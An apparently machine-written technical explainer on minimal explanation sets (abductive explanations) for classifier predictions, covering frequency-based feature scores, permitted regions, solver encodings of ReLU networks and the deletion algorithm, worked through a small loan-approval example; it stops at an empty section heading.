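# Minimal explanation sets for neural network predictions, and ranking features by how often they appear in them

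## What is a minimal explanation set?

A minimal explanation set is a group of input features whose values alone guarantee a trained model's prediction for a particular input. Removing any feature from the set breaks that guarantee. The concept comes from explainable AI, the study of why machine-learning models produce their outputs. It belongs to the field's logic-based approaches, which require an explanation to hold for every input it covers, not just for most inputs in a sample. One prediction often has several minimal explanation sets, and researchers have proposed measuring a feature's importance by the share of these sets that contain it.

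The models are mostly classifiers, which are functions that take an input and return one of a finite number of classes, e.g., "approve" or "reject" for a loan application. Features are the variables that make up the input, such as the columns of a table, pixels or words. In *No silver bullet*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) treat an explanation as the answer to why the model returns this class for this input. Their answer is a set of features. It leaves out the model's inner workings, which they take to be of little interest to the person who has to act on the decision.

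Better-known tools such as LIME and SHAP instead give each feature a number, estimated from the model's outputs at sampled inputs. In *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023) attribute the main weakness of these tools to sampling, which covers only a small fraction of the possible inputs. Logic-based methods cover all of them but require considerably more computation.

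### A one-unit network as an example

A network with a single unit is enough to illustrate the definitions. It has four features, x1 to x4, each of them either 0 or 1, and it computes the score

s = 2x1 + x2 + x3 − 2

The network returns class 1 if s is at least 0.5 and class 0 otherwise. The fourth feature has weight zero, so it does not appear in the formula. If x1 is 0, the score is x2 + x3 − 2, which is at most 0, so the class is 0. If x1 is 1, the score is x2 + x3, which exceeds the threshold when at least one of them is 1. On these inputs, the network therefore computes the rule "x1 and (x2 or x3)".

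*A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2021) uses a loan rule of the same form. Its classifier receives four features of an applicant: being employed (x1), being male (x2), owning property (x3) and living in the city centre (x4). It accepts applicants who are employed and are either male or property owners, so x4 has no effect on the decision. The input (1,1,1,1) represents an employed man who owns property and lives in the centre. His score is 2 and his class is 1.

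### Sufficient sets

Let f be the classifier, v the input and S a set of features. S is a *sufficient set* for the prediction f(v) if

f(x) = f(v) for every permitted input x that has xi = vi for all i in S.

If the features in S keep their values from the given input, the class stays the same whatever permitted values the other features take. In the example, the permitted values are 0 and 1. For real-valued features, the choice of permitted region changes which sets are sufficient. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev read such a set as a rule of the form "if these features have these values, then the class is c", which has no exceptions among the permitted inputs.

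For the input (1,1,1,1), the set {1,2,4} leaves only x3 free. The score is 2 if x3 stays at 1 and 1 if x3 changes to 0. The class is 1 either way, so the set is sufficient. The set {2,3} is not sufficient because it leaves x1 free, and the score drops to 0 when x1 is 0.

For a score that is a weighted sum, *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) avoids trying all the combinations by considering only the worst value each free feature could take. In the example, moving x1 from 1 to 0 lowers the score by 2, moving x2 or x3 lowers it by 1 each, and moving x4 doesn't change it. The score of 2 is 1.5 above the threshold, so a set is sufficient exactly when the features outside it can lower the score by at most 1.5 together. x1 must therefore be in the set, along with at least one of x2 and x3. Of the 16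 possible sets, six are sufficient: {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,2,3}, {1,2,4}, {1,3,4} and {1,2,3,4}. A network with hidden layers does not reduce to one such sum, so the same check generally requires a solver.

### Minimal and smallest sets

Sufficiency alone explains very little. The set of all features is always sufficient because it leaves nothing free to change, as *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) points out in its definition for graph models. A *minimal explanation set* is therefore a sufficient set with no sufficient proper subset. Four of the six sets above are not minimal. For example, {1,2,4} contains the sufficient set {1,2}, so feature 4 is unnecessary. The two minimal sets are {1,2} and {1,3}.

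The second condition can be checked for a set of 20 features with 20 tests, one for the removal of each feature, instead of testing all 1,048,575 proper subsets. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev explain that this is enough because sufficiency is monotone, meaning that adding a feature to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, since fixing more values leaves fewer inputs on which the class could change. Suppose S is sufficient and removing any single feature makes it insufficient. Any proper subset T of S lacks at least one feature j of S, so T is contained in S without j. If T were sufficient, S without j would also be sufficient by monotonicity, which contradicts the assumption. Therefore, no proper subset of S is sufficient.

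Minimal explanation sets for the same input can differ in size, and one with the fewest features is called a *smallest explanation set*. Both minimal sets for (1,1,1,1) have two features, so both are smallest. The input (0,0,0,1) has class 0, and {1} is sufficient because with x1 at 0 the score cannot rise above 0. But {2,3} is also sufficient, because with x2 and x3 at 0 the score is at most 0 whatever x1 is. Removing either feature from {2,3} would make it insufficient, so it is minimal, even though it has twice as many features as {1}. *FAME* (2026), a paper on neural networks, illustrates the difference between minimal and smallest sets with this same pattern.

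Most work looks for minimal sets rather than smallest ones because they take less computation to find. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) report that finding one minimal set takes one solver call per feature, while finding a smallest set may in the general case take exponentially many calls.

### Contrastive sets

A *contrastive set* explains why the model did not return some other class. It is a minimal set of features that can change the prediction while all other features keep their given values. The input (1,1,1,1) has two contrastive sets, {1} and {2,3}. Setting x1 to 0 lowers the score to 0. Changing both x2 and x3 also lowers it to 0, but changing only one of them leaves it at 1.

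Liu and Lorini's example of a loan applicant, Alice, shows the practical difference between the two kinds of set. Alice is employed, lives in the centre, is not male and owns no property, so her input is (1,0,0,1), and the classifier rejects her. Her only minimal explanation set is {2,3}, which means that as long as she is neither male nor an owner, the classifier rejects her whatever her job or address. Her contrastive sets are {2} and {3}, which means that changing either her gender or her property ownership alone would have got her the loan. An applicant could use the information in the contrastive sets, and a court might want to see it.

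Each family of sets determines the other, and algorithms that list all the sets for an input rely on this. One consequence, stated in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), is that a feature belongs to some minimal explanation set exactly when it belongs to some contrastive set. A feature that belongs to at least one minimal explanation set is *relevant* for the prediction. In the example, x1, x2 and x3 appear in both families for (1,1,1,1), and x4 appears in neither.

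### Why count the sets?

A method that returns a single minimal explanation set has to pick one, and the definition gives no basis for the choice. Ignatiev and colleagues' basic procedure starts with all the features and tries to drop them one at a time. If it tries x2 before x3, it ends with {1,3}, which in the loan example means "employed and an owner". If it tries x3 before x2, it ends with {1,2}, which means "employed and male". Both sets correctly explain the same approval by the same classifier, but only the second shows that the classifier uses gender.

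Biradar and colleagues give the example of a rule that approves a loan if the applicant is over 20 and wants the money for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has more than 50,000 in the bank. An applicant who meets all of these conditions has three minimal explanation sets: age together with purpose, credit score alone, and bank balance alone. An applicant who receives only the first set learns that age and purpose were enough for approval, but cannot tell whether their credit score played any role.

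Showing every minimal explanation set is practical when there are three, but hardly when there are thousands. Marques-Silva and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers (simple probabilistic models, not neural networks) on 37 datasets and listed the minimal explanation sets for 94,174 inputs. Some inputs had only one set, but the average was 29,207.5. The true average may be higher, because the program stopped at one million sets per input.

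Counting is a way to condense such a list. The *frequency score* of a feature i for a given input is

score(i) = (number of minimal explanation sets that contain i) / (number of minimal explanation sets)

For (1,1,1,1) there are two sets, {1,2} and {1,3}. Feature x1 is in both and scores 2/2 = 1. Features x2 and x3 are in one each and score 1/2 = 0.5. Feature x4 is in neither and scores 0. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023) introduced the score in this form in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, and their first example has the same structure. In it, a boosted tree model (a sum of small decision trees) predicts whether a person earns less than 50,000. For one person the model has two minimal explanation sets, education with working hours and education with marital status, so education scores 1 and the other two features score 0.5. With education and working hours fixed, the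 trees' weights can add up to at most −0.0010, and the predicted class would change only above zero, so the prediction is guaranteed, though by a narrow margin.

A score of 0.5 for x2 means that x2 appears in half of the minimal explanation sets. It does not mean that x2 contributes half of the output, or that changing it would change the prediction in half of the cases. The scores for an input add up to the average size of its sets, which is 2 in the example, rather than to 1. A score above 0 means that the feature is relevant, as Yu and colleagues note, and a score of 1 means that every minimal explanation set contains the feature.

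The count ignores how large the sets are. In Biradar and colleagues' loan example, each of the four features appears in one of the three sets, so all four score 1/3. Arguably the credit score matters more than age, since it is enough to secure the loan by itself, while age is enough only together with the loan's purpose. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this objection and also define a weighted version in which larger sets count for less.

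### Origin and names

In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) defined these sets for classifiers that compute the probability of a class from the features and answer "yes" if it exceeds a threshold. They convert the classifier into a decision diagram, a graph that gives the same answers, and compute the explanations from the diagram. Their example is university admission with four yes-or-no features: work experience, first application, entrance exam and grades. The decisions they list for all 16 possible applicants imply three minimal explanation sets for an applicant with a yes on all four: work experience and grades; first application, exam and grades; and work experience, first application and exam.

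They called the sets prime implicant explanations, or PI-explanations. In logic, a prime implicant of a formula is a combination of conditions that makes the formula true and contains no superfluous condition, as "employed and male" does for the loan rule. Ignatiev and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks the same year by encoding the network as a system of constraints. Their name, abductive explanation, refers to abduction, which is reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would entail it. Here the observation is the prediction, and the hypotheses are the feature values. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) defend this comparison in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, but report some dispute over how well it fits. A third name, sufficient reason, goes back to *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020). Darwiche and Ji (2022) confirm in *On the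 Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* that all three names mean the same thing.

The scores came later. In 2020 Marques-Silva and colleagues counted how often features appear in the sets, but they did so to check other explanation tools. *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (2021) studied the count as an importance score in its own right, called the Holler-Packel index, which political scientists and game theorists use to measure the power of voters. In 2023 Yu and colleagues and Biradar and colleagues independently proposed scores computed from the minimal explanation sets. Biradar and colleagues use the plain count, without dividing by the number of sets. Both versions rank the features of a single input the same way, but with the plain count, an input with many sets will have larger numbers throughout.

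The definition has changed little since 2018. Recent papers on neural networks, such as *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) and *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026), still use it, though the second uses another name, "minimal sufficient explanation".

| Term | Other names in the literature |
|---|---|
| Sufficient set | weak abductive explanation (weak AXp), sufficient explanation |
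| Minimal explanation set | abductive explanation (AXp), PI-explanation, sufficient reason, minimal sufficient explanation |
| Smallest explanation set | cardinality-minimal explanation |
| Contrastive set | contrastive explanation (CXp), necessary reason |
| Frequency score | formal feature attribution (FFA); as a plain count, Holler-Packel index or hit rate |

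## Which changes to the other features must the prediction survive?

Whether a set of features is sufficient depends on the values that the remaining features may take. In the loan example, every feature was 0 or 1 and a free feature could take either value, so there was little to decide. When the features are incomes or pixel intensities, or depend on each other, someone has to choose which inputs the check covers. These inputs are called the *permitted region*.

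Shrinking this region leaves fewer inputs that could change the prediction, so a set that is sufficient for a large region is also sufficient for any smaller region inside it. Each minimal explanation set for the large region therefore contains one for the small region. But the number of minimal sets can go up or down, and the frequency score changes with it.

Researchers have mainly required the prediction to hold as the other features vary over the whole feature space, within a box around the input, among the inputs that obey known constraints, or among the inputs in a data sample. Some also require it to hold only with a probability above a threshold, rather than always.

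### The whole feature space

The original definition lets the free features take any values in their domains. In *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues describe a male patient with blood type O+, a height of 1.82 m and a weight of 90 kg, whom a model classifies as at risk of a disease. If height and weight form a minimal explanation set, the model gives the same answer for everyone of that height and weight, whatever their sex and blood type. None of the other choices offers a stronger guarantee, but this one holds only at the exact values of the fixed features, so it does not cover a patient who is 1.81 m tall. For tree ensembles, Izza and colleagues widen the fixed values into ranges, such as 1.80 to 2.50 m, so that one explanation covers more people.

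Requiring the prediction to survive any change to the other features often produces a large explanation set. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, consider a classifier with three unbounded real-valued features. It returns class 1 if x1 lies strictly between 0 and 2 and 4x1 is at least x2 + x3. For the input (1,1,1), the only minimal explanation set is {1,2,3}, because any feature left free can move far enough to change the class. An explanation that lists every feature is of little use. If the features may move by at most 1 in total, {1} is enough, because with x1 fixed at 1, x2 + x3 cannot exceed 3, and the class changes only when that sum exceeds 4.

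The more common objection is that the feature space includes many inputs that never occur. Several of the alternatives exist for this reason.

### A box around the input

Huang and Marques-Silva check only inputs within a distance ε of v. If the distance is the largest change in any single feature, these inputs form a box in which each free feature may change by at most ε. Keeping the features in the set at their original values guarantees that the box contains no adversarial example, meaning an input close to the original that receives another class. Robustness tools already search for adversarial examples, and according to Mencia and colleagues (2026), logic-based explanation currently scales about as well as those tools. *VeriX* (2022) uses the same kind of region for neural networks but requires only that the output change by no more than a chosen amount.

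The one-unit network illustrates how ε affects the sets if its four features can take any real value between 0 and 1 and the input is still (1,1,1,1). Every feature is at its upper limit, so a free feature can only decrease. Freeing x1 lowers the score by at most 2ε, freeing x2 or x3 lowers it by at most ε each, and freeing x4 doesn't lower it. As before, the class stays at 1 as long as the total drop is at most 1.5.

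With all four features free, the drop is at most 4ε. This cannot change the class up to ε = 0.375, so the only minimal explanation set is the empty one. Fixing either x2 or x3 alone limits the drop to 3ε, which preserves the class up to ε = 0.5. Fixing x1 alone, or x2 and x3 together, limits it to 2ε, which preserves the class up to ε = 0.75. Beyond 0.75, the set must contain x1 along with x2 or x3.

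| ε | Minimal explanation sets | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Score of x3 | Score of x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.375 | the empty set | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| above 0.375, up to 0.5 | {1}, {2}, {3} | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| above 0.5, up to 0.75 | {1}, {2,3} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| above 0.75, up to 1 | {1,2}, {1,3} | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The network and the input are the same in every row. x1 has twice the weight of x2 and x3, but it ranks first only at ε = 0.8. At 0.3 it ties with x4, whose weight is zero, and at 0.6 it ties with x2 and x3. A frequency ranking therefore means little without the value of ε used to compute it. Giving smaller sets more weight would put x1 ahead at 0.6, because {1} is smaller than {2,3}, but not at 0.45, where all three sets have one member.

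The number of sets in the table rises from one to three, then falls to two. This contradicts Huang and Marques-Silva's remark that the number never decreases as ε grows. Their formal result is weaker and does hold: a group of features that can change the prediction within some distance can also do so within any larger distance.

The minimal explanation sets also depend on how we measure distance. Suppose ε limits the sum of all the changes instead of each change separately. At ε = 1, the only minimal explanation set is {1}, because changing x2 and x3 can lower the score by only 1 in total, while changing x1 can lower it by 2. The box with the same ε gave {1,2} and {1,3}.

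The main objection to the box is that its definition doesn't determine ε. If ε is too small, the empty set explains everything, and if it is too large, the sets become unwieldy again. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* describes the standard explanation of one image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, as "too large to be meaningful" at ε = 0.25. The network comes from research on training for provable robustness, so it should be a favourable case. In tables, the same ε also cannot sensibly apply to an age in years and an income in euros unless someone rescales them first.

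Words have no natural distance between them, but a language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the distance between embeddings can be measured. In *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, La Malfa and colleagues (2021) require the prediction to stay the same under any bounded change to the embeddings of the words outside the set. If the allowed region around the embedding of "good" contains the embedding of "great", the guarantee covers that substitution. The region also contains points that correspond to no word, and the prediction must stay the same at those points too, so the set may include more words than real substitutions would require.

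### Only inputs that obey known constraints

Features in real data are rarely independent. Cooper and Amgoud (2023), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, give the example that men cannot be pregnant. If an analyst can list such constraints, the region can be limited to inputs that satisfy them. The guarantee then covers every possible case, as long as the list is correct.

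If everyone who owns property has a job, then in the earlier loan rule with features of 0 or 1, ownership alone guarantees approval for the applicant (1,1,1,1). The minimal explanation sets change from {1,3} and {1,2} to {3} and {1,2}, and the score of x1 falls from 1 to 1/2. That seems reasonable, since knowing that the applicant owns property already tells us that they have a job.

Constraints can also bring features that have no effect on the classifier into minimal explanation sets. One of Cooper and Amgoud's examples has two features, a and b, and returns class 1 exactly when a is 0. Over the whole feature space, the input with both features at 0 has a single minimal explanation set, {a}. If a constraint rules out inputs with a = 1 and b = 0, every remaining input with b = 0 also has a = 0, so {b} becomes a minimal explanation set too. Both features then score 1/2, even though the classifier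 doesn't use b.

The number of these superfluous sets can grow exponentially, as Cooper and Amgoud show with a classifier that returns the value of its last feature. Suppose there are 11 features, and a constraint makes the last one 1 exactly when at least five of the other ten are. For the input with every feature at 1, if the prediction must hold across the whole feature space, the only minimal explanation set contains just the last feature. If it must hold only for inputs that obey the constraint, any five of the other ten features are also sufficient, because they force the last one to be 1. This adds 252 sets, for a total of 253. The last feature appears in one of them and scores 0.004, while each of the others appears in 126 and scores about 0.5, so the only feature the classifier uses ranks last.

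Cooper and Amgoud attribute the explosion to definitions that remove impossible inputs but ignore that, among the remaining inputs, one explanation can follow from another. They compare sets by coverage, meaning the possible inputs to which each set applies, and discard a set if another one covers everything it covers and more. In the example with 11 features, every possible input with the chosen five features at 1 also has the last feature at 1, but not the other way round, so only the set with the last feature remains. If several sets cover exactly the same inputs, they keep one. Comparing coverage makes the computation harder and still requires a list of constraints. A doctor could write one for a table of patients, but it is hard to imagine the equivalent list for the pixels of a photograph.

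### Only inputs in a data sample

When nobody can write the constraints down, a sample of inputs can replace them. A set is then sufficient if every input in the sample that matches v on the set has the same class as v. *The Explanation Game* (2025) suggests using the original dataset as the sample, or points generated the way LIME does. The method needs only the model's predictions, so it works for networks whose internals are secret or too complex to analyse. But the explanation is rigorous only for the sample, as Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva (2026) point out in *Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations*.

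*Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (IJCAI 2025) gives a small example of the difference, with four binary features and a dataset containing seven of the 16 possible inputs. A decision tree that a standard program learned from this dataset uses only x1, so {1} is the only minimal explanation set for (1,1,1,1) over the whole feature space. Over the dataset alone, {2,4} is also a minimal explanation set, because no class 0 input in the dataset has both x2 and x4 equal to 1. Features x2 and x4 therefore each score 1/2, the same as x1, although the tree never tests them.

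Once the dataset includes the other nine inputs with their classes, the sets for (1,1,1,1) are {1,2} and {2,4}, and x2 has the highest score, 1. *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* calls sample-based sets optimistic because more data can force features into a set but cannot take any out. The paper tests its algorithms on 30 datasets of 1,000 to over a million rows, but it explains the classes recorded in the data rather than a network's predictions. The results are good evidence that the algorithms can handle large samples, but they don't show how well sample-based sets describe a trained network.

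Sample-based explanations can contradict each other. Cooper and Amgoud imagine a classifier that separates mammals from other animals. It classifies a mouse as a mammal because mice feed their young with milk, and an eagle as a non-mammal because eagles lay eggs. Both explanations can pass the check if the sample has no platypus, but a platypus meets both conditions, so the explanations imply different classes for it. If the check covers the whole feature space, at least one of them fails, because the classifier gives the platypus only one class.

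Real-valued features cause a further problem. If an applicant earns 41,273 a year and nobody else in the sample earns exactly that, income is sufficient by itself, but only because there is no other input to compare. Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues mention that values can be sorted into bins, or treated as equal when they differ by less than a chosen amount. Either way, the analyst has to make a choice much like choosing ε. Their sets averaged 2.48 features in tests on 35 datasets. Short sets are easier to read, but a check that covers few inputs can be expected to produce them.

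### A probability threshold

The last option keeps the whole feature space but tolerates some failures. In the definition that Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, study, a set S qualifies if

Pr( f(x) = f(v), given that xi = vi for all i in S ) ≥ δ

for a chosen threshold δ. With δ = 1 this is the ordinary definition when the number of possible inputs is finite. In their example, a decision tree, features 1 and 3 together guarantee the class, while feature 3 alone preserves it for 15 of 16 inputs, or 93.75%. If δ is 0.93, feature 3 is enough.

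In the loan example, fixing employment alone preserves the approval of (1,1,1,1) in three of the four combinations of x2 and x3. At δ = 0.75, the only minimal set is {1}, so x1 scores 1 and the other features score 0. At δ = 0.5, {2} and {3} also qualify, and the three features tie. Above 0.75, the minimal sets are again the original two. The scores depend on δ much as they depend on ε.

A 75% guarantee does not specify which cases make up the other 25%. Here they are the employed applicants who are neither male nor property owners, such as Alice, whom the classifier rejects. The 75% figure also counts every combination of values equally, because Izza and colleagues assume that features are independent and uniformly distributed. If most of the lender's employed applicants were like Alice, employment would lead to approval far less than 75% of the time.

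Adding a feature to the set can lower the probability. If nothing is fixed, the loan rule rejects five of the eight combinations of x1, x2 and x3, or 62.5%. When x1 is fixed at 1, as for Alice, it rejects only one in four. With δ = 0.6, the empty set therefore explains her rejection, but {1} does not. Because sufficiency is no longer monotone, a procedure that removes one feature at a time can stop at a set that still contains a smaller qualifying set. Izza and colleagues rarely saw this in their experiments, but they tested decision trees, naive Bayes models and decision graphs, not neural networks. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2024) consider exact computation of these sets "most often unrealistic".

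### Replacing features with a baseline value

Many explanation tools use a simpler test, replacing the features outside the set with a baseline value, such as zero, the average or a grey pixel, and checking whether the class stays the same. Sufficient input subsets, another set-based explanation method, use this test. Because the test tries only one alternative input, it doesn't guarantee that the class would stay the same for others.

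In the earlier one-unit network with values between 0 and 1, {1} passes with a baseline of 0.5, because keeping x1 at 1 gives a score of 2 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 = 1. But with x2 and x3 at 0.2, the score is 0.4 and the class is 0. A baseline of 0 gives {1,2} and {1,3}, the same sets as testing the whole feature space. The two tests agree in this example because no weight is negative, so 0 is the worst value for every feature that matters. In a network with hidden layers, the worst value for one feature can depend on the values of others, so there may be no single baseline that reveals every failure.

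### Inputs that never occur

If the prediction must hold over the whole feature space, impossible inputs can add unnecessary features to the explanation. Cooper and Amgoud describe a classifier that returns class 1 if a or b is 1. For the input with both at 0, the minimal explanation set is {a,b}. If a = 1 never occurs together with b = 0, then {b} is enough, and a was in the set only because of that impossible combination. Images have this problem on a much larger scale, since most combinations of pixel values look like noise. A box with a small ε excludes the most extreme of them, but even a small change to each pixel can produce an image that no camera would take.

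The usual defence of including such inputs is that the network will still classify them if it receives them. Sensors fail, clerks mistype, and attackers look for inputs that the developers did not expect. Huang and Marques-Silva interpret a minimal set for an ε region as an irreducible reason why the model has no adversarial example there. This interpretation would fail if the region excluded unusual inputs, which are the ones an attacker would use. The defence therefore seems right for security, but it is weaker for a rejected loan applicant, who gains nothing from an explanation that also covers inputs such as pregnant men.

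Counting gives a separate reason to prefer the whole feature space or a box. In both, the free features can vary independently, so a feature with no effect on the output cannot belong to any minimal explanation set. If a set contained such a feature, freeing it would add only inputs that match ones already checked except in that feature. The class would stay the same, so the set would not be minimal. This is why x4 scores 0 in every row of the table. Constraints and samples do not guarantee this, as {b} and {2,4} showed. If the scores are meant to describe the trained network, the whole feature space or a box with a stated ε is the safer basis, even if it includes some impossible inputs.

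## How is one minimal explanation set computed for a trained network?

Checking whether a set is sufficient in a network with hidden layers takes more than adding up the worst drops in the score. The usual approach is to write the network as a system of constraints and have a solver search for an input that keeps the values of the features in the set but gets a different prediction. Computing one minimal explanation set takes a series of these searches.

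### Writing a network as constraints

Most networks in this literature consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise:

y = max(0, a1x1 + … + anxn + b)

The sum is linear, which solvers handle well, but the maximum is not. Ignatiev and colleagues use an encoding that Fischetti and Jo published in 2018. It writes the sum as the difference between two non-negative variables, y and r, and adds a binary variable z that records which of them is zero:

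a1x1 + … + anxn + b = y − r
y ≥ 0, r ≥ 0, z is 0 or 1
if z = 1, then y ≤ 0
if z = 0, then r ≤ 0

If z is 1, y has to be 0 and r equals the absolute value of the negative sum. If z is 0, r has to be 0 and y equals the sum. Either way, y is the output of the ReLU.

If the sum always lies between −L and U, the constraints y ≤ U(1 − z) and r ≤ Lz can replace the two if-then conditions. Ignatiev and colleagues prefer the if-then form because it doesn't require good values for L and U.

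The one-unit network from the loan example can include a ReLU without any change to its classes, because its threshold of 0.5 is above zero. With features between 0 and 1, the sum lies between −2 and 2, so the constraints are:

2x1 + x2 + x3 − 2 = y − r
0 ≤ y ≤ 2(1 − z)
0 ≤ r ≤ 2z
z is 0 or 1

The class is 1 if y is at least 0.5. In a deeper network, the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next, and every ReLU adds its own y, r and z. The encoding omits the final softmax step, which turns class scores into probabilities, because softmax doesn't change which score is highest.

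### How a solver answers a verification query

A *verification query* is a test of whether the network assigns a different class to any input in a given region. To test whether a set S is sufficient, we add the equation xi = vi for every feature in S, let the other features vary over the permitted region, and require the class to differ from the original. S is sufficient if these constraints have no solution. Any solution is a *counterexample*, an input that matches v on S but receives another class.

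For the input (1,1,1,1), the set {1,3} is sufficient because no solution gives class 0 when x1 and x3 are fixed at 1. The equation becomes 1 + x2 = y − r, and class 0 requires y < 0.5. If z is 1, then y is 0 and r would have to be −(1 + x2), but r cannot be negative. If z is 0, then r is 0 and y is at least 1, which is too large for class 0.

One ReLU gives two cases to check, but 20 ReLUs give up to 1,048,576. Solvers avoid checking most of them by calculating bounds. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* describes the standard method, branch and bound. The solver calculates a lower bound on the margin by which the original class beats its closest rival anywhere in the region. If the bound is positive, no counterexample exists. If it isn't, and a quick search for a counterexample also fails, the solver picks a ReLU, splits the problem into one part where the ReLU's sum is negative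 and one where it isn't, and repeats the procedure on both.

A small network shows why splitting helps. Suppose a free feature u varies between −1 and 1, two hidden units compute max(0, u) and max(0, −u), and the network subtracts both from 1.6. The class is 1 if the result is at least 0.5. Interval bound propagation, the simplest bound method, considers each unit separately. Each can reach 1, so the method gives a lower bound of −0.4, which is too low to prove that the class is always 1. But the two units can't both be positive. If we split on whether u is negative, one unit is 0 in each case and the other is at most 1, so the result is at least 0.6 and the class is always 1.

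A *complete verifier* keeps splitting until it finds a proof or a counterexample, however long that takes. A bound-based verifier calculates bounds without a full search and returns "unknown" if they are too loose. More precise bound methods, such as CROWN and DeepPoly, track how each unit depends on the input. They would settle this example without a split, but their bounds can still be too loose for others.

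### The deletion algorithm

Ignatiev and colleagues' basic procedure, often called the deletion algorithm, uses these queries as follows:

1. Fix every feature at its value in the given input.
2. Take the next feature in some chosen order and free it, together with all the features freed so far.
3. Ask the solver for a counterexample. If none exists, leave the feature free. If one exists, fix the feature again for good.
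4. Continue until every feature has had its turn. The features that are still fixed form a minimal explanation set.

The algorithm needs exactly one query per feature, so an MNIST image of 28 by 28 pixels takes 784 queries. The following runs on the input (1,1,1,1) show how two feature orders lead to its two minimal explanation sets. Features again take the values 0 and 1.

| Order | First query | Second query | Third query | Fourth query | Result |
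|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3, x4 | free x1: counterexample (0,1,1,1), so fix x1 | free x2: none | free x2, x3: counterexample (1,0,0,1), so fix x3 | free x2, x4: none | {1,3} |
| x4, x3, x2, x1 | free x4: none | free x4, x3: none | free x4, x3, x2: counterexample (1,0,0,1), so fix x2 | free x4, x3, x1: counterexample (0,1,1,1), so fix x1 | {1,2} |

The final set is sufficient because the algorithm frees a feature only after the solver has proved that the predicted class stays the same when all the free features vary together. The set is also minimal. For each feature j in it, the solver found a counterexample when the algorithm tried to free j, and that counterexample changed only j and features that were already free. Those features stayed free until the end, so the same counterexample shows that the final set without j is not sufficient. Because this holds for every j in the set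 and sufficiency is monotone, no proper subset is sufficient.

The counterexamples also show how the prediction could change. *VeriX* returns one for each feature in the set, with no extra computation. In its explanation of a handwritten "1", some pixels are included to rule out an "8", and others to rule out a "5" or a "2".

### The first experiments

In 2019, Ignatiev and colleagues published the first tests of this approach on neural networks. They used 12 tabular datasets with 9 to 32 features and 164 to 691 inputs, and trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 units. All were at least 92% accurate. They counted a run as a success if it explained every input in the dataset within 30 minutes on a laptop.

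The paper compares CPLEX, a solver designed for linear constraints with some integer variables, with Yices2, the best of four solvers for general logical formulas. CPLEX found a minimal explanation set in 0.06 to 0.85 seconds on average, depending on the dataset. Yices2 was faster on average for two datasets, heart disease and congressional votes, although the paper describes CPLEX as consistently faster. Yices2 did not finish on one of the other datasets.

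The sets were often large, averaging 28.5% to 86.7% of the features depending on the dataset, with a mean of 60.5% across datasets. For some inputs, the set included every feature. For one member of Congress in the voting data, four separately trained networks gave sets of three to five votes, compared with nine for the Bayesian network classifier that Shih and colleagues had explained. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that neural networks may generalise better. But the comparison is between different classifiers, so little can be concluded from it about the explanation methods.

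MNIST was much harder, even though the networks had one hidden layer of 15 or 20 units and only had to tell two digits apart, such as 1 and 3. CPLEX took about 53 seconds per set, while the general solvers did not produce any in an hour. The average set contained 64% of the pixels, or about 500.

### Choosing the order

The order in which the algorithm tries to free features can change the size of the set it finds. In the loan example, the input (0,0,0,1) has two minimal explanation sets, {1} and {2,3}. If the algorithm tries x1 first, it frees x1 but then has to keep both x2 and x3. If it tries x2 and x3 first, it frees both and keeps only x1. Freeing the feature with the largest weight early leaves less room to free several weaker features without changing the prediction.

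The order in which pixels are tested also determines whether people can make sense of the result. Ignatiev and colleagues first went from the top left to the bottom right, which freed the top of the image and left an explanation in the bottom part. That explanation was correct but gave no reasonable hint of why the network classified the image as a 1 or a 3. Starting with the pixels farthest from the centre, or with the dark ones, gave sets that looked more sensible.

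*VeriX* orders the pixels by how sensitive the network is to each one. It changes each pixel in turn, either setting it to zero or inverting it, and records how much the network's confidence in the predicted class falls. The deletion algorithm then tries to remove the least sensitive pixels first. On MNIST, with pixels allowed to change by up to 5%, the sets averaged 181 pixels with this order and 294 with a random one. On GTSRB, a dataset of traffic sign photographs, with changes of up to 0.5%, the difference was smaller, 357 against 384. These sets are far smaller than those from 2019, but much of the reduction is probably due to the smaller range of allowed pixel changes.

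However, setting a pixel to zero is a poor test of what happens when it may change by only 1%. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor, VeriX+, that takes ε into account. For each pixel, it computes a lower bound on the predicted class's score when only that pixel varies by up to ε. It tries the pixels with the highest bounds first. This reduced the average set from 569 to 356 pixels for a convolutional network on GTSRB, but made little difference on MNIST.

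Neither order guarantees a smallest set, because both are based on each feature alone, whereas the algorithm frees features together. Any order based on sensitivity also tends to produce sets of sensitive features. A single set found this way is therefore not a random draw from all the minimal explanation sets, and using it to measure feature importance would partly repeat the sensitivity ranking.

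### Freeing features in groups

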